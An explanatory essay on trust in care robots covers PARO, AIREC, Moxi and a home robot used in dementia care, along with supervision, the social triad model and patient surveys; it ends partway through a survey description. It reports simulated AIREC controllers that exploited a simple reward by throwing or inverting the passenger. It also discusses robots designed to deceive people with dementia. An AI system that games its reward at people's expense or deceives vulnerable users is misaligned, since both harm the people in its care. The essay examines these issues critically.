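# Trust in care robots and the role of human professional supervision

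## What care robots do and what it means to trust them

A care robot gives physical, practical or social help to people who need care, or to those who care for them. Care recipients may be hospital patients, care-home residents or people living at home with support. Some care robots remind people to drink or take their medicine, some keep them company, some carry supplies around hospitals, and a few, still in laboratories, lift people out of bed. Care recipients are often frail, and some cannot tell whether a robot is working properly. Whether they can trust it therefore depends partly on the people who supervise it and those who do the things it cannot.

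Much of the interest in care robots comes from a shortage of care workers. Across 31 OECD countries, there are on average five long-term care workers for every 100 people over 65, and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers*, notes that this ratio has hardly changed in more than a decade. O'Sullivan also gives an estimate that industrialised countries would need over 60% more of these workers by 2040 just to keep today's ratio of carers to patients. Japan's health ministry expects a shortage of about 590,000. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), gives figures of 2.126 million care workers in Japan in 2023 and 2.72 million needed in 2040. Closing the gap would take about 37,000 additional workers a year, but the workforce grew by 487 in 2024.

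Public funders in Japan and the United States pay for care-robot research because of numbers like these, but the numbers are not evidence that the robots work.

### Four kinds of robot

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts care robots by how they help. Socially assistive robots help mainly by talking to people, prompting them or keeping them company. Physically assistive robots help people move, wash, eat and exercise. Teleoperated robots let a clinician or carer act from a distance, and service robots fetch, carry and clean, with little patient contact.

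The kinds of care robot overlap, and researchers use the terms for them inconsistently. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviews work in which "socially assistive" also covers lifting robots, and a "service robot" can be one that moves a patient from bed to wheelchair. A finding about trust in "socially assistive robots" may therefore concern a toy seal or a machine that lifts people, so it helps to check which kind was studied.

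PARO, a toy seal, is a simple socially assistive robot. It has touch sensors and microphones, and it moves, blinks and makes seal noises without an operator when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite pooled trial evidence that PARO can reduce agitation and improve mood in people with dementia when the sessions are structured and part of the activity schedule. They advise against simply leaving it in a common room, so someone still has to decide who holds the seal, when and for how long.

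Lifting is much harder for a machine, and it is the job care workers would have most reason to hand over. In Japan, they lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* (November 2026) what they believe is the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer of a medical mannequin by a humanoid robot with nobody intervening. Their robot, AIREC, which has a wheeled base and two arms, lifted the mannequin off the bed, carried it to the wheelchair and put it down. The team trained its controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and then replayed the resulting movements on the real robot.

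The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and AIREC can carry at most about 35 kg. To hold a 50 kg adult half a metre away, each shoulder motor would have to supply roughly 375 newton metres of torque, but the present motors supply 220. The replay was also "open-loop", meaning that the robot followed a fixed sequence without adjusting to the body in its arms. The lift itself involved "no human intervention", but the team had to match the simulated room closely to the real one beforehand, and some replays of the same sequence failed.

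Between 2006 and 2015, earlier Japanese robots such as RIBA moved living people, with a caregiver there to lift the legs or adjust for the person's height. AIREC works without a caregiver but does not yet move living people. Stronger motors exist, so Miller and colleagues regard safety as a more fundamental obstacle than strength, because a typical neural-network controller offers no guarantee against dangerous movements when the situation changes slightly.

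Teleoperated robots are designed to rely on human help. temi, a screen on a wheeled base, can drive itself to a resident, who then talks with a relative or clinician by video call. Residents in early trials took an interest in it as long as staff scheduled the sessions and chose the content. Makers of household robots are adopting the same arrangement. 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid for housework rather than care, comes with "basic autonomy", and its owner can schedule a 1X employee to supervise it remotely during chores it has not learned. According to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company had not specified as of August 2026 which tasks the robot would do alone. Anyone who bought one to look after a parent would struggle to know in advance what it could do without remote help.

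Service robots are the care robots most established in daily use. One of them, Moxi, carries medicines, lab samples and supplies in more than 25 American hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a second version in August 2026 that can finish a delivery without a wireless connection and run for up to 18 hours a day. People still start and end each delivery. At UT Southwestern, an American medical centre, staff request a delivery at a kiosk, and a nurse puts the item into a locked drawer and sends the robot off.

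Robots sometimes need a person's help partway through a task as well. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington State, introduced 14 Moxis in 2023 and had dropped them by early 2025. The nursing site Nurse.org reported in *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* that nurses complained the robots got in the way and needed a person's help to move between floors. Management found that the robots were not used enough to justify their cost. Diligent Robotics claims that the new version of Moxi can resolve more situations on its own. An executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits its Moxis with more than 40,000 deliveries, but that count does not show that patients or nurses are better off. Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare* that neither Moxi nor TUG, another hospital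 delivery robot, had any peer-reviewed evidence of usefulness, from its makers or from anyone else.

### The care home and the private home

Where a robot works matters about as much as what kind it is. Care homes are difficult places for robots to work because walkers, hoists and oxygen stands crowd the corridors and the staff change with each shift. But staff are usually on site and make scheduled rounds, so if a robot fails, there is a fair chance that someone who can help is nearby. Staff know whom to call, and with a little training they can reset a stuck robot or move it out of the way. Aged-care regulation, infection control and accreditation audits also apply to the equipment.

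Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe private homes that depend on family and visiting carers, often with long gaps between visits, and have very little technical help. General consumer and privacy law mostly applies there instead of care regulation. The same researchers warn of a grey zone in which home systems pass as consumer or lifestyle products even though they influence someone's care.

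Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, lives with a care robot in Durham, New Hampshire. He and his wife Brenda call it Robbie. It is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a gripper that costs nearly $30,000, and a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs it as a trial. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, reports that it comes out several times a day to remind Brian to eat, drink or take his medicine. It also plays him an exercise video and gives washing prompts, but only after he has entered the bathroom. Brenda used to order groceries because she was afraid to leave him for long, but now she goes out. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she said. The tasks O'Brien describes do not include helping Brian up if he falls.

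In *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, the university's own account of the project, Sanborn (2025) quotes one investigator who calls the robots "fully autonomous" and another who calls the system a research prototype "maintained by graduate students". Both descriptions can be true, because the robot runs from hour to hour without an operator. But the team fitted the software separately to each of the five families in the pilot, and each new household brought new technical problems. A family that bought the same robot without the laboratory's support would get something quite different.

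Care robots involve the care recipient, the family, the care workers, the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the robot into use), the maker, and the regulator who sets the rules on safety and privacy. In a care home, these are mostly separate people. In the Marquis apartment, Brenda is both wife and caregiver, and the university is both the deployer and the maker of much of the software. The interests of these groups can conflict. Clinicians may want detailed data that a resident would rather nobody recorded, and staff may welcome a machine that saves them time when the family wants human contact.

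### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, without assuming that it has good will or obligations. A woman who stops setting her own alarm because a robot brings her tablets at eight is relying on the robot, much as she relies on the lift. Trust is accepting vulnerability to another in the expectation that it will do what matters to you. The woman trusts when she swallows the tablets without looking at them, since a wrong one could hurt her and she depends on another to get them right.

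Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires good will from the one trusted. If it does, a robot can't be trusted in this sense, because it has no good will. A patient could still rely on a robot that dispenses her medication, but she would be trusting the pharmacist who filled it.

AIREC's simulated trials suggest that this matters in practice. Miller and colleagues trained a comparison controller with a simpler reward, given for getting the robot's hands to the person and the person to the wheelchair. On the longer route, one of the five training runs succeeded. Of the robots produced by the other four, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air, and one flipped the person over. Nothing in the controller corresponded to regard for the passenger. The researchers supplied that by changing the reward so that moving the person counted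 only while the robot held them close.

Robotics has a similar distinction. Gul and colleagues report that performance-based trust is confidence in a robot's reliability and competence at a task, without requiring a human supervisor to monitor it. Relation-based trust is acceptance of the robot as a trusted social agent. The wording about monitoring is odd in care because it makes supervision seem like a sign that trust is missing, when the woman with the tablets may be confident because a nurse checks the robot's log every evening. Gul and colleagues also describe a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they saw it as an extension of the researchers. Apparent trust in a robot may be trust in the people behind it, or sociotechnical trust, which is trust in the whole arrangement of robots, care workers, supervisors and institutions.

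Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a robot deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The woman may refuse the tablet robot even if it is excellent, or be fond of it even if it is faulty. Her trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. If the robot keeps time and counts tablets well but cannot detect that she is dizzy or that a doctor changed her prescription last night, it makes sense for her to rely on it for timing and counting and to tell a nurse about the dizziness.

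Calibrating trust in a robot is harder for one person than for an institution, because one person has fewer chances to see its errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same robot works in a private home and a care home, and in both places hands over a wrong dose once in 200 times. A woman at home who takes two doses a day would get a wrong one about every hundred days, and she could stop checking in between. A care home with 60 such residents would have about four errors a week, and the manager would soon know if anyone there was checking.

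Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot can do, and it causes direct harm. For example, the woman takes the wrong tablet, or her daughter goes out relying on an alarm that never sounds. Professionals can overtrust too, because people who oversee a machine tend to accept its output and miss its errors, which is known as automation bias. Undertrust is trust that falls short of what the robot can do, and its harm is easier to overlook. The woman leaves her tablets in the cup, or the nurse recounts every dose and the robot adds work to an already short-staffed ward. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable a technically capable system if its alerts are unpredictable or disrupt their work.

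Refusal alone does not prove undertrust. One man in the New Hampshire pilots was at first interested in a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for a walk. He later found it intrusive because he knew he could manage without it, though he did not dispute its accuracy. MultiCare's nurses had worked alongside Moxi, so their low opinion of it may have been well calibrated. It is hard to judge from outside whether Brenda Marquis overtrusts Robbie. That depends on how long she is away, whether an alert would reach her, and what Brian does when he ignores a prompt.

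### Supervising the robot and complementing it

People can make a robot safer to depend on through professional supervision or complementary care, which discussions of "human involvement" often treat as the same thing. Professional supervision is oversight by trained people with the authority to set the robot's tasks, watch it, stop it, and change or withdraw it. In complementary care, people give care alongside the robot, doing what it cannot or should not do.

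When a robot delivers tablets, the pharmacist who checks its load and the nurse who reads its log and can halt its round are both supervising it. A nurse gives complementary care by noticing that a patient is pale, asking why she didn't take yesterday's dose and sitting with her while she takes today's. On a ward, the same nurse may do both within a minute.

Supervision of the robot and complementary care for the person can still fail separately. A well-supervised robot can hand the right tablets to a woman whom nobody has spoken to all day, and a devoted caregiver may not know that the robot's software changed overnight, or have the authority to stop it if she did. In the Marquis home, graduate students look after the robot and Brenda looks after Brian. When she goes to her mahjong game, the students may still be able to attend to the robot, but the complementary care stops until she comes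 back.

In a care home or hospital, nurses who supervise robots have less time for patients, and a shortage of nurses is a large part of the reason for using robots. A robot that needs a lot of supervision could leave a ward with less human care than it had before.

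## The argument for trusting a team of people and robots

One reason to spend staff time on supervision is that a team of people and robots may deserve trust when the robot alone would not. Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025) defend this idea in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* against critics of social robots in care, who object that robots cannot take part in humane, emotional relationships and so cannot give the full care that many people want and deserve.

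Llorca Albareda and colleagues argue that we need to know whether care robots are trustworthy before we can say whether they are ethically acceptable. They distinguish three levels of trust: rational, motivational, and personal or intimate. Some care, especially of highly dependent people, calls for intimate trust, and they accept that nobody can have an intimate relationship with a robot. But care also involves the other two levels, and in their view robots are trustworthy at the rational level and at a "thin" motivational level, so they can be useful even though they can't provide every part of care. They therefore think we should morally assess sociotechnical trust, which is placed in a team of humans and robots.

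Rational trust is based on reasons to expect a job to go well, such as a good record or a passed test. Motivational trust concerns why the other party acts. A patient who trusts a nurse in this way expects the patient's need to motivate her to come. Personal trust belongs to a relationship between two particular people and does not automatically transfer to a stranger with the same skills and motives.

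It is less clear what "thin" motivational trust could be, since a robot has no motives in the ordinary sense. But it does have objectives, and its designers can tie them to the interests of the person it cares for. The engineers of the lifting robot AIREC did this when they changed its reward to discourage dangerous lifts. If thin motivational trust means something like this, it is largely trust that the designers gave the robot the right objectives.

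Llorca Albareda and colleagues blame two misconceptions for the critics' position. Their argument suggests that these are treating intimate trust as the only trust in care and judging the robot as if it worked alone. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects a tablet dispenser because it cannot love anybody, but a weaker one to critics who worry about substitution, such as Sparrow and Sparrow, who argue that robots may reduce the human contact older people get. Trusting the team addresses that worry only if enough people stay in it. A critic of this kind can accept all three levels and still expect a care home that buys a tablet-dispensing robot to lose the nurse who used to chat while handing out the tablets.

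### One resident's day

An invented case helps show what the levels require. Edith is 84, lives in a care home and walks with a frame. Her husband Tom died four years ago. The home has a robot that brings tablets, helps with washing, listens for falls and can hold a conversation.

At eight the robot brings Edith her tablets. She has to trust that they are the right ones and on time, which is rational trust. The robot can justify this trust if the pharmacist loads it correctly and its error record is good. One morning there is a new white tablet in the cup, and Edith wants to know whether the doctor who prescribed it remembered her dizziness. She is asking whether somebody paid attention to her, so this trust is motivational, and not of the thin kind. The robot can read out the prescription, but only a nurse or doctor can answer for the decision.

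Washing is harder to classify. The water must not scald the patient and the robot's arm must not let her slip, so she needs rational trust again. The robot should also slow down when she flinches and stop when she tells it to, even if that puts it behind schedule. Designers can build in these responses, so thin motivational trust may be enough.

*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) notes an argument that some care recipients may prefer a neutral robot in certain situations and find that it protects their dignity better than a human caregiver. Edith may be embarrassed to be naked when she is washed, but she might still want Maria, the care worker she knows best, while the man next door might want the robot. The level of trust depends on the person as well as the task, so the home has to ask each resident and cannot rely on a list of duties.

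If Edith falls at two in the morning, she needs somebody to come, even though her fall alarm seems to call only for rational trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm detects 95 falls in 100 and that night staff respond soon enough to 80% of its alerts. Help then arrives in time after 76 falls in 100 (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76). A perfect alarm would raise this only to 80, but with the same imperfect alarm, staff who responded soon enough to 95% of alerts would raise it to about 90.

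If the night staff also make rounds and catch half of the remaining 24 falls in time, the team catches 88 falls in 100. If the staff stop making rounds because they have come to depend on the alarm, the figure drops back to 76. The same robot can therefore be part of a safer or a less safe team, and Edith cannot tell which by looking at the robot.

In the evening Edith wants to talk about Tom. The robot can remember his name, ask about the wedding and listen to the same story every night without irritation, and she may enjoy that. But to share her grief with someone, she needs personal trust, which the robot cannot offer. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* explains this through mutual vulnerability, arguing that care changes morally when one participant cannot be affected in return. Maria, who knew Tom, can be affected. An agency worker on her first night may have too little time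 and too little history with Edith to do much better than the robot, so a human carer's presence does not by itself create personal trust.

Bubeck et al. (2024) describe a similar division, in which robots are functional tools and human caregivers connect with residents and build trust. Edith's day suggests that a single task can also be divided between robot and caregiver, since the tablets were the robot's job until she asked a question about them.

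### Reliance without good will

Many philosophers would object to calling a robot trustworthy. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, explains that philosophers shaped their theories of trust partly to distinguish it from reliance on objects. A ladder that breaks under us has not betrayed us, because it never made a commitment. For Holton, trusting someone includes being ready to feel betrayed. O'Neil compares trust to a gift that the other person should value. Even Hardin's more calculating theory, in which people trust those who have their own reasons to look after them, requires the trusted party to have interests.

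The disagreement is about more than wording, because people use blame and resentment to hold one another to account. If Maria promises to come back after lunch and doesn't, Edith can be angry with her, and Maria can explain, apologise and do better tomorrow. Getting angry at a robot achieves none of this, and it could distract Edith from the manager who decided to give the robot Maria's job.

In *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, Safdari argues that thinkers such as Ryan, Bryson and Metzinger, who hold that we should speak only of a robot's reliability and predictability, misdescribe how people interact with robots. Some older adults seem to side with the thinkers Safdari criticises, since *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions* found that words like "sincere" and "moral" did not fit what built their trust.

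The line between trust and reliance is less sharp than the ladder suggests. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability* (Kropf, 2025) draws on Nguyen, who doubts the contrast between betrayal and mere disappointment. Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people might take even towards some objects.

Kropf also distinguishes trusting someone for a particular good from simply trusting them. Edith could trust the robot to give her the right tablets at eight o'clock, but many philosophers find trusting it outright unimaginable because a robot lacks judgement and cannot reflect on what it does. Kropf adds that trust can reduce vulnerability as well as create it. For example, a man who lets a robot help him out of bed becomes vulnerable by depending on the machine, but less vulnerable in that he can now get up.

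All of this would still hold if we said "rely on" instead of "trust". The reliance view seems right about the robot, and it weakens the team argument surprisingly little, since Edith can still trust the people who load the robot, check it and answer for it. We do have to drop the claim that the robot itself is trustworthy at the motivational level, even in a thin sense, because the motives are the designers'.

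### Trusting an appearance

People's attitudes are not always this clear-cut. Sweeney describes a study in which people over 50 lived with a large rabbit-shaped robot. One participant told it that there would not be much time to talk on Saturday because a son was visiting. Others missed it when the study ended.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose view Sweeney discusses, thinks that this kind of trust grows out of social relations. People trust a robot if it appears to take part in social life well, and it may not matter whether it has a mind. This view is somewhat plausible because trust between people seldom starts with an assessment either. Edith never assessed Maria before letting her help with her shoes, but came to trust her as they got used to each other.

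But explaining how trust grows does not show whether it is deserved. Massaguer Gómez (2025), in *Should we Trust Social Robots?*, accepts that people develop something like interpersonal trust in social robots, but calls this trust without trustworthiness because the robots seem to lack the properties needed to be trustworthy or even untrustworthy. Massaguer Gómez concludes that we should not trust them, at least for now, because they could do harm and it might be unclear who should repair it.

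Sweeney sets out how the appearance that produces trust might also undermine it:

1. Social interaction with robots leads people to trust them.
2. It does so because designers make the robots imitate behaviour that creates trust between humans.
3. In humans, this behaviour is good though fallible evidence of a cooperative attitude.
4. In robots, it is no evidence of a cooperative attitude.
5. People who trust social robots wrongly assume that the behaviour is sufficient evidence of one.
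6. Their trust is therefore unwarranted.

Sweeney then rejects the fifth step. Tallant, another philosopher, imagines a five-year-old called Wiley whose sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is communicating with him. Wiley trusts the blackboard, but he shouldn't. Most people with a robot companion are not in his position, because they know it is a machine. In Sweeney's "fictional dualism", a social robot is a manufactured product onto which its user projects a fictional character. The owner of a PARO seal might call it Snowy, enjoy Snowy's company and grieve when it breaks, much as people cry over a film character, and still know that Snowy has no inner life.

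Knowing this does not make the owner safe, because the manufacturer could alter PARO's software to record private conversations and sell the recordings without making Snowy any less charming. Sweeney concludes that trust in Snowy has to rest on a separate judgement that PARO is a reliable product, which includes doing nothing beyond its advertised purpose. Sweeney wants people to keep track of what their devices can do and what upgrades are for, and wants manufacturers to disclose all their devices' capabilities.

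Neither Edith nor most of her family can inspect a software upgrade. A professional supervisor can ask the maker what has changed, test the robot again and refuse the update. Sweeney does not use this as an argument for supervision, but it seems to be a good one. If residents cannot judge the product by the robot's friendly behaviour, someone else has to check it for them.

### Deception and the ethics of care

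Sweeney's reply to the façade problem assumes that the user can step back from the fiction. Some people with dementia cannot do this reliably. They may be closer to Wiley than to the owner of Snowy, and the question of deception arises again for them.

Chan (2020), in *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots*, separates an internal side of care, which includes feeling and understanding, from an external side, which includes kind words, a pat on the back and a smile. Robots lack the internal side but can display the external one, and this can mislead people. Chan treats deception as wrong by default and would allow it with vulnerable people only under four conditions:

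- The developer's intention towards the care recipient is ethical.
- The consequences are in fact good for that person.
- There is no viable alternative without deception.
- The deception infringes the person's autonomy no more than other means would.

Chan tests the conditions on Simulated Presence, a recording for people with Alzheimer's disease. A family member talks about shared memories as if on a telephone call, and the patient may mistake each replay for a new conversation. Good intentions don't justify using the recording unless somebody also shows that it improves the patient's emotional well-being and asks whether people could find time for real conversations instead.

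This last requirement is demanding as written, but a care home can weaken it by cutting evening staff. Real conversation then stops being a "viable alternative", the recording becomes easier to justify, and the home benefits from a shortage it created. To prevent this, whoever applies Chan's conditions should ask what a reasonably staffed home could offer, and should probably not be the person who sets the staffing budget.

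Tamir thinks that deception threatens autonomy because it deprives people of true information for their choices, such as whether to accept care from a robot at all, and may interfere with their ability to go on living the life they have embraced. But constantly reminding people that a humanoid robot is a machine would undo the trust and cooperation that its makers want for the patient's good. Tamir therefore proposes "minimally-necessary deception". In Edith's home, this might allow a robot to speak in a warm voice but not to claim that it misses her.

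More broadly, Chan proposes that designers take the ethics of care as their main framework. This approach starts from relationships in which people depend on one another and values attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to the person receiving care. Chan argues that it gives designers more concrete guidance than general codes for robots do and is closely tied to maintaining trust. Robots should assist human caregivers, not replace them in direct contact with patients. Chan also endorses "supervised autonomy", an idea from Coeckelbergh and colleagues, and expects it to increase trust among those involved.

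Tamir replies that care ethics is inadequate for care by robots and proposes a separate "ethics of techno-care" with its own requirements for transparency, privacy and accountability. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* partly supports this worry: when technology mediates care, attentiveness comes to depend on data, responsibility spreads over many parties, and responsiveness is simulated.

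These problems are serious if we ask whether the robot cares well, but less so if we ask whether Edith is well cared for, because her care also involves Maria, who can respond. Care ethics may therefore be a good standard for judging a team even if it is a poor one for judging a robot.

### The deployer behind the robot

So far, trusting the team has been a philosophical proposal. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Social Triad Model* that people already judge robots by the humans behind them. Researchers usually study just the user and the robot. Cameron and colleagues add the deployer, whoever the user sees as responsible for the robot. That may be a manager, a company or a research team, and need not be the party that owns or programs the machine.

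The deployer decides why the robot is there, what it may do and who sees the information it collects. A user can judge from experience whether the robot works reliably, but its benevolence is harder to judge because a friendly manner may reflect the deployer's intentions or hide them. Cameron and colleagues therefore expect users who are suspicious of the deployer to trust the same robot less after the same interaction. They also predict that the robot's apologies may then backfire.

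The main evidence for this argument comes from factories. The researchers planned three studies using the same robot arm and task. Participants guided the arm over transparent tubes to pick out bolts. At a university, staff and students volunteered with few concerns. The task was unrelated to their work, so they had nothing to lose, and the researchers came from their own institution.

At a local manufacturing firm without a union, workers feared that the firm would use poor results in the study to choose whom to make redundant. The researchers ran focus groups and design workshops with them, promised to release only combined data, and explained that they were independent of the firm. The workers then took part, although neither the robot nor the task had changed. At a unionised aerospace firm, workers were already in dispute with management over automation. They dismissed the researchers'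 assurances of independence, management thought it would be impossible to hold workshops, and the study never took place.

The sequence is suggestive, but it is not an experiment. The three workplaces differed in many ways besides trust in the deployer, including experience with machines and fear for jobs. Nobody measured trust in the deployer, and the aerospace firm yielded no data on the robot. Cameron and colleagues also built the model from these cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it. They say that the model "still remains to be formally tested".

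A focus group dealt more directly with care. Its eleven participants, five men and six women aged 18 to 30, came from a university's list of research volunteers. In a two-hour workshop, they used LEGO bricks to build a story about a robot caring for someone. They then rebuilt it with the opposite tone, adding a problem to a happy story or improving an uncomfortable one.

At first, several participants imagined a robot that would not judge them and would keep their secrets better than a person. One put such a robot in a competitive workplace, where people rarely share their problems. When they reversed the stories, participants began to doubt that the robot would keep their secrets and to wonder who else was listening. One pointed out that a manager might exploit everything the robot learned about the staff. Another imagined nursing robots complaining that a nurse kept slowing them down by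 talking to patients.

Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the group was too small to show how common these worries are. The participants were also young and were not recruited as care recipients or care workers. They talked about imaginary robots, and being asked to reverse a happy story encouraged them to look for trouble. But the instruction did not specify the source of the trouble, and it is interesting that they attributed it to the people who controlled the robot.

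A real hospital project provides some support for this argument. *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* reports that some children's caregivers extended their trust in the clinicians almost automatically to the robot. Others considered the robot's purpose, and were happy for it to learn about a child to interact better with that child, but less happy for it to collect data for learning in general.

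The triad explains how trust in a nurse might extend to a robot, but not whether it should. If Edith accepts the robot because Maria recommends it, and Maria has never seen its error record, Edith's trust in Maria has led her to overtrust the robot. A well-liked nurse could cause such overtrust more effectively than a smiling face on a screen. Cameron and colleagues say that deployers must become worthy of trust, and in a care home that has to include knowing what errors their robot makes.

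### What supervision can make trustworthy

Whether supervision makes a robot trustworthy, or only gives people a trustworthy supervisor, depends on what the supervisor does. If a pharmacist checks every cup after the robot has filled it, the robot is no more reliable than before, and Edith can stop checking only because the pharmacist does it for her. But if a supervisor finds that the robot misreads one kind of label, and takes the robot out of use until the maker has fixed the fault, the robot itself becomes more reliable.

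Both kinds of supervision protect Edith, but the pharmacist's check ends when the pharmacist goes home, while the repaired label reader still works at the weekend. A family that bought the same model for use at home might get the repair without the pharmacist's check.

Trusting a team can also make it harder to see who failed. Suppose Edith gets the wrong tablet. The pharmacist loaded the robot correctly, but an update changed how it reads the labels. The nurse who normally reviews the log was covering another floor because the manager had cut a shift. Everyone can truthfully say that the team let Edith down, which can be more comfortable than blaming any one member, and nobody in particular has to explain the mistake.

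People may already be inclined to look beyond the robot for someone to blame. Cameron and colleagues cite research in which participants shifted some blame for a robot's error to its owner, but did not shift blame for a human's error to that person's manager. This at least holds a human responsible, but the owner is not always the person who made the mistake. In Edith's case, the manager, the maker and the nurse all have something to explain.

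Sociotechnical trust is easier to defend as many specific trusts than as a general feeling about the whole team. Kropf's distinction between trusting someone and trusting them for something helps to identify those specific trusts. Edith's family should be able to replace "we trust the team" with a list: the pharmacist for the loading, the nurse for the log, the manager for enough staff to read it, and the maker for warning of updates. If they can't name someone for a task, they have found a gap before it causes an accident. In *Ethical Orientation through Systematics*, Loos and Reinhardt (2025) argue that entrusting a robot with a task always involves trusting institutions, developers and regulators. They want to make these hidden relations explicit so that people can assess them.

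A person with dementia may be unable to follow such a list or remember that there is a pharmacist, but that does not rule out trust altogether. Most hospital patients never think about the people who sterilise the instruments, yet depend on them without worry. If trust can be an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen suggests, Edith could trust the team without picturing it.

However, Edith could not calibrate her trust. Other patients can learn that the sterilising department has made mistakes and ask to go elsewhere. If Edith develops dementia, she may not notice errors, connect them with the robot or remember them the next day. Her calm acceptance would then be poor evidence that the arrangement is good. Her family and the professionals would have to judge it for her, and guidance for them is still at an early stage. Ware et al. (2025) offer preliminary recommendations for using social robots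 with older adults who have major neurocognitive disorders, and call for standard guidelines.

Staff who judge on Edith's behalf should still take her reactions into account, even if she pushes away a robot that works perfectly. The argument of Llorca Albareda and colleagues can show that a team deserves her trust, but it cannot make her feel safe with a machine at her bedside. She might take tablets from the robot only when Maria stands next to it. In that case, Maria is doing work that the robot's specification leaves out, and the home needs to know what will happen on Maria's day off.

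## What patients and older people trust

Edith is fictional, and researchers know little about how many real people would react to a robot as she does. Gul and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of older adults' trust in socially assistive robots, published between 2013 and 2024. Of these, 49% took place in laboratories and only 11% in homes. Participants met an actual robot in 23 of the studies. Another 13 used pictures, videos or simulations, and the other 11 used no robot at all.

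Participants in the studies were mostly healthy, and some were not old. In one study, the average age was 24. Much of what we know about trust in care robots therefore comes from people who do not need care, many of whom have never encountered a care robot.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure trust. Gul and colleagues count 24 studies that used established questionnaires, but several of these measure acceptance of a technology as a stand-in for trust. The Almere questionnaire, designed for older people and assistive robots, covers ten topics. Trust is one of them, with the item "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice". Another 18 studies used questions the researchers wrote themselves. One study also looked at behaviour. Its participants played an escape-room game with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, and the researchers counted following its instructions as trust.

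These measures can easily give different results. A woman may accept a robot because her daughter paid for it, but not trust it with her medication. Someone playing a game may follow a robot's directions because nothing bad can happen. Neither person has made themselves truly vulnerable to the robot.

Gul and colleagues propose combining questionnaires with observed behaviour, such as how often someone interrupts the robot, and bodily signs, such as heart rate. This should work better than questionnaires alone, especially for people who have trouble remembering or describing what they felt. But a fast pulse would be hard to interpret while a machine is lifting someone out of bed.

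Trust is also a minor topic in the wider literature on technology for home care. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* (Felber, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 156 papers, of which 19 raised the issue of trust and 55 raised no ethical issue.

### The public and people who need care

Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports that most people do not want a robot to care for them, although public support for robots is growing. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, surveyed 228 people in Germany online and found that respondents trusted technical-looking robots in factories more than they trusted robots in care. The respondents' average age was about 35, so most were probably imagining a need for care they did not have.

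*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether needing care affects how people feel about care robots. Its 1,273 participants, all living in the United States, took part in a vignette experiment, in which people judge described situations whose details vary at random. They imagined moving into a care home where either a human caregiver or a robot was responsible for their ward. They then read two scenes, one in which the caregiver brought them a glass of water and encouraged them to drink, and one in which the caregiver helped them with personal hygiene. They rated how comfortable they would feel on a scale from 0 to 6.

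On average, participants were less comfortable with the robot (3.71) than with the human (4.39). But the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care did not rate the robot lower. The averages below come from the regression results of Schönmann and colleagues.

| Scene and participants | Human caregiver | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drink, not in need of care | 4.85 | 3.96 |
| Drink, in need of care | 4.86 | 4.98 |
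| Hygiene, not in need of care | 3.84 | 3.21 |
| Hygiene, in need of care | 4.82 | 4.87 |

The researchers had expected people to mind the robot most when it helped with hygiene, but the gap was larger for the glass of water. Perhaps people who are not used to help with hygiene feel exposed whoever gives it, so the robot adds less to their discomfort.

The result for people who need care is encouraging but less solid than the size of the whole study suggests. Only 57 of them read about each kind of caregiver. They reported their need for care in answer to a single question, and about 74% of them were men, although most participants in the full sample were women. When the researchers allowed the robot's effect to vary with age and gender, the difference between people with and without care needs remained significant for the drink but not for hygiene. Comfort is also not the same as trust,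 because someone can feel comfortable with a robot that is about to give her the wrong tablet.

All participants learned from the instructions that human caregivers and robots shared the work in this care home, so nobody rated a home without human staff. The presence of staff matters because most Americans in a Pew survey cited by Schönmann and colleagues did not want a care robot for themselves or a relative, and the most common reason was the loss of human contact. People who need care may be comfortable with a robot on the ward as long as human staff are also in the building.

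A survey in Hong Kong found a much larger difference for one task. In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) asked 385 people aged 65 or over whether they would prefer help from a human or a robot with 48 tasks at home, on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot). They also assessed how much help each person needed with activities such as bathing, dressing and eating.

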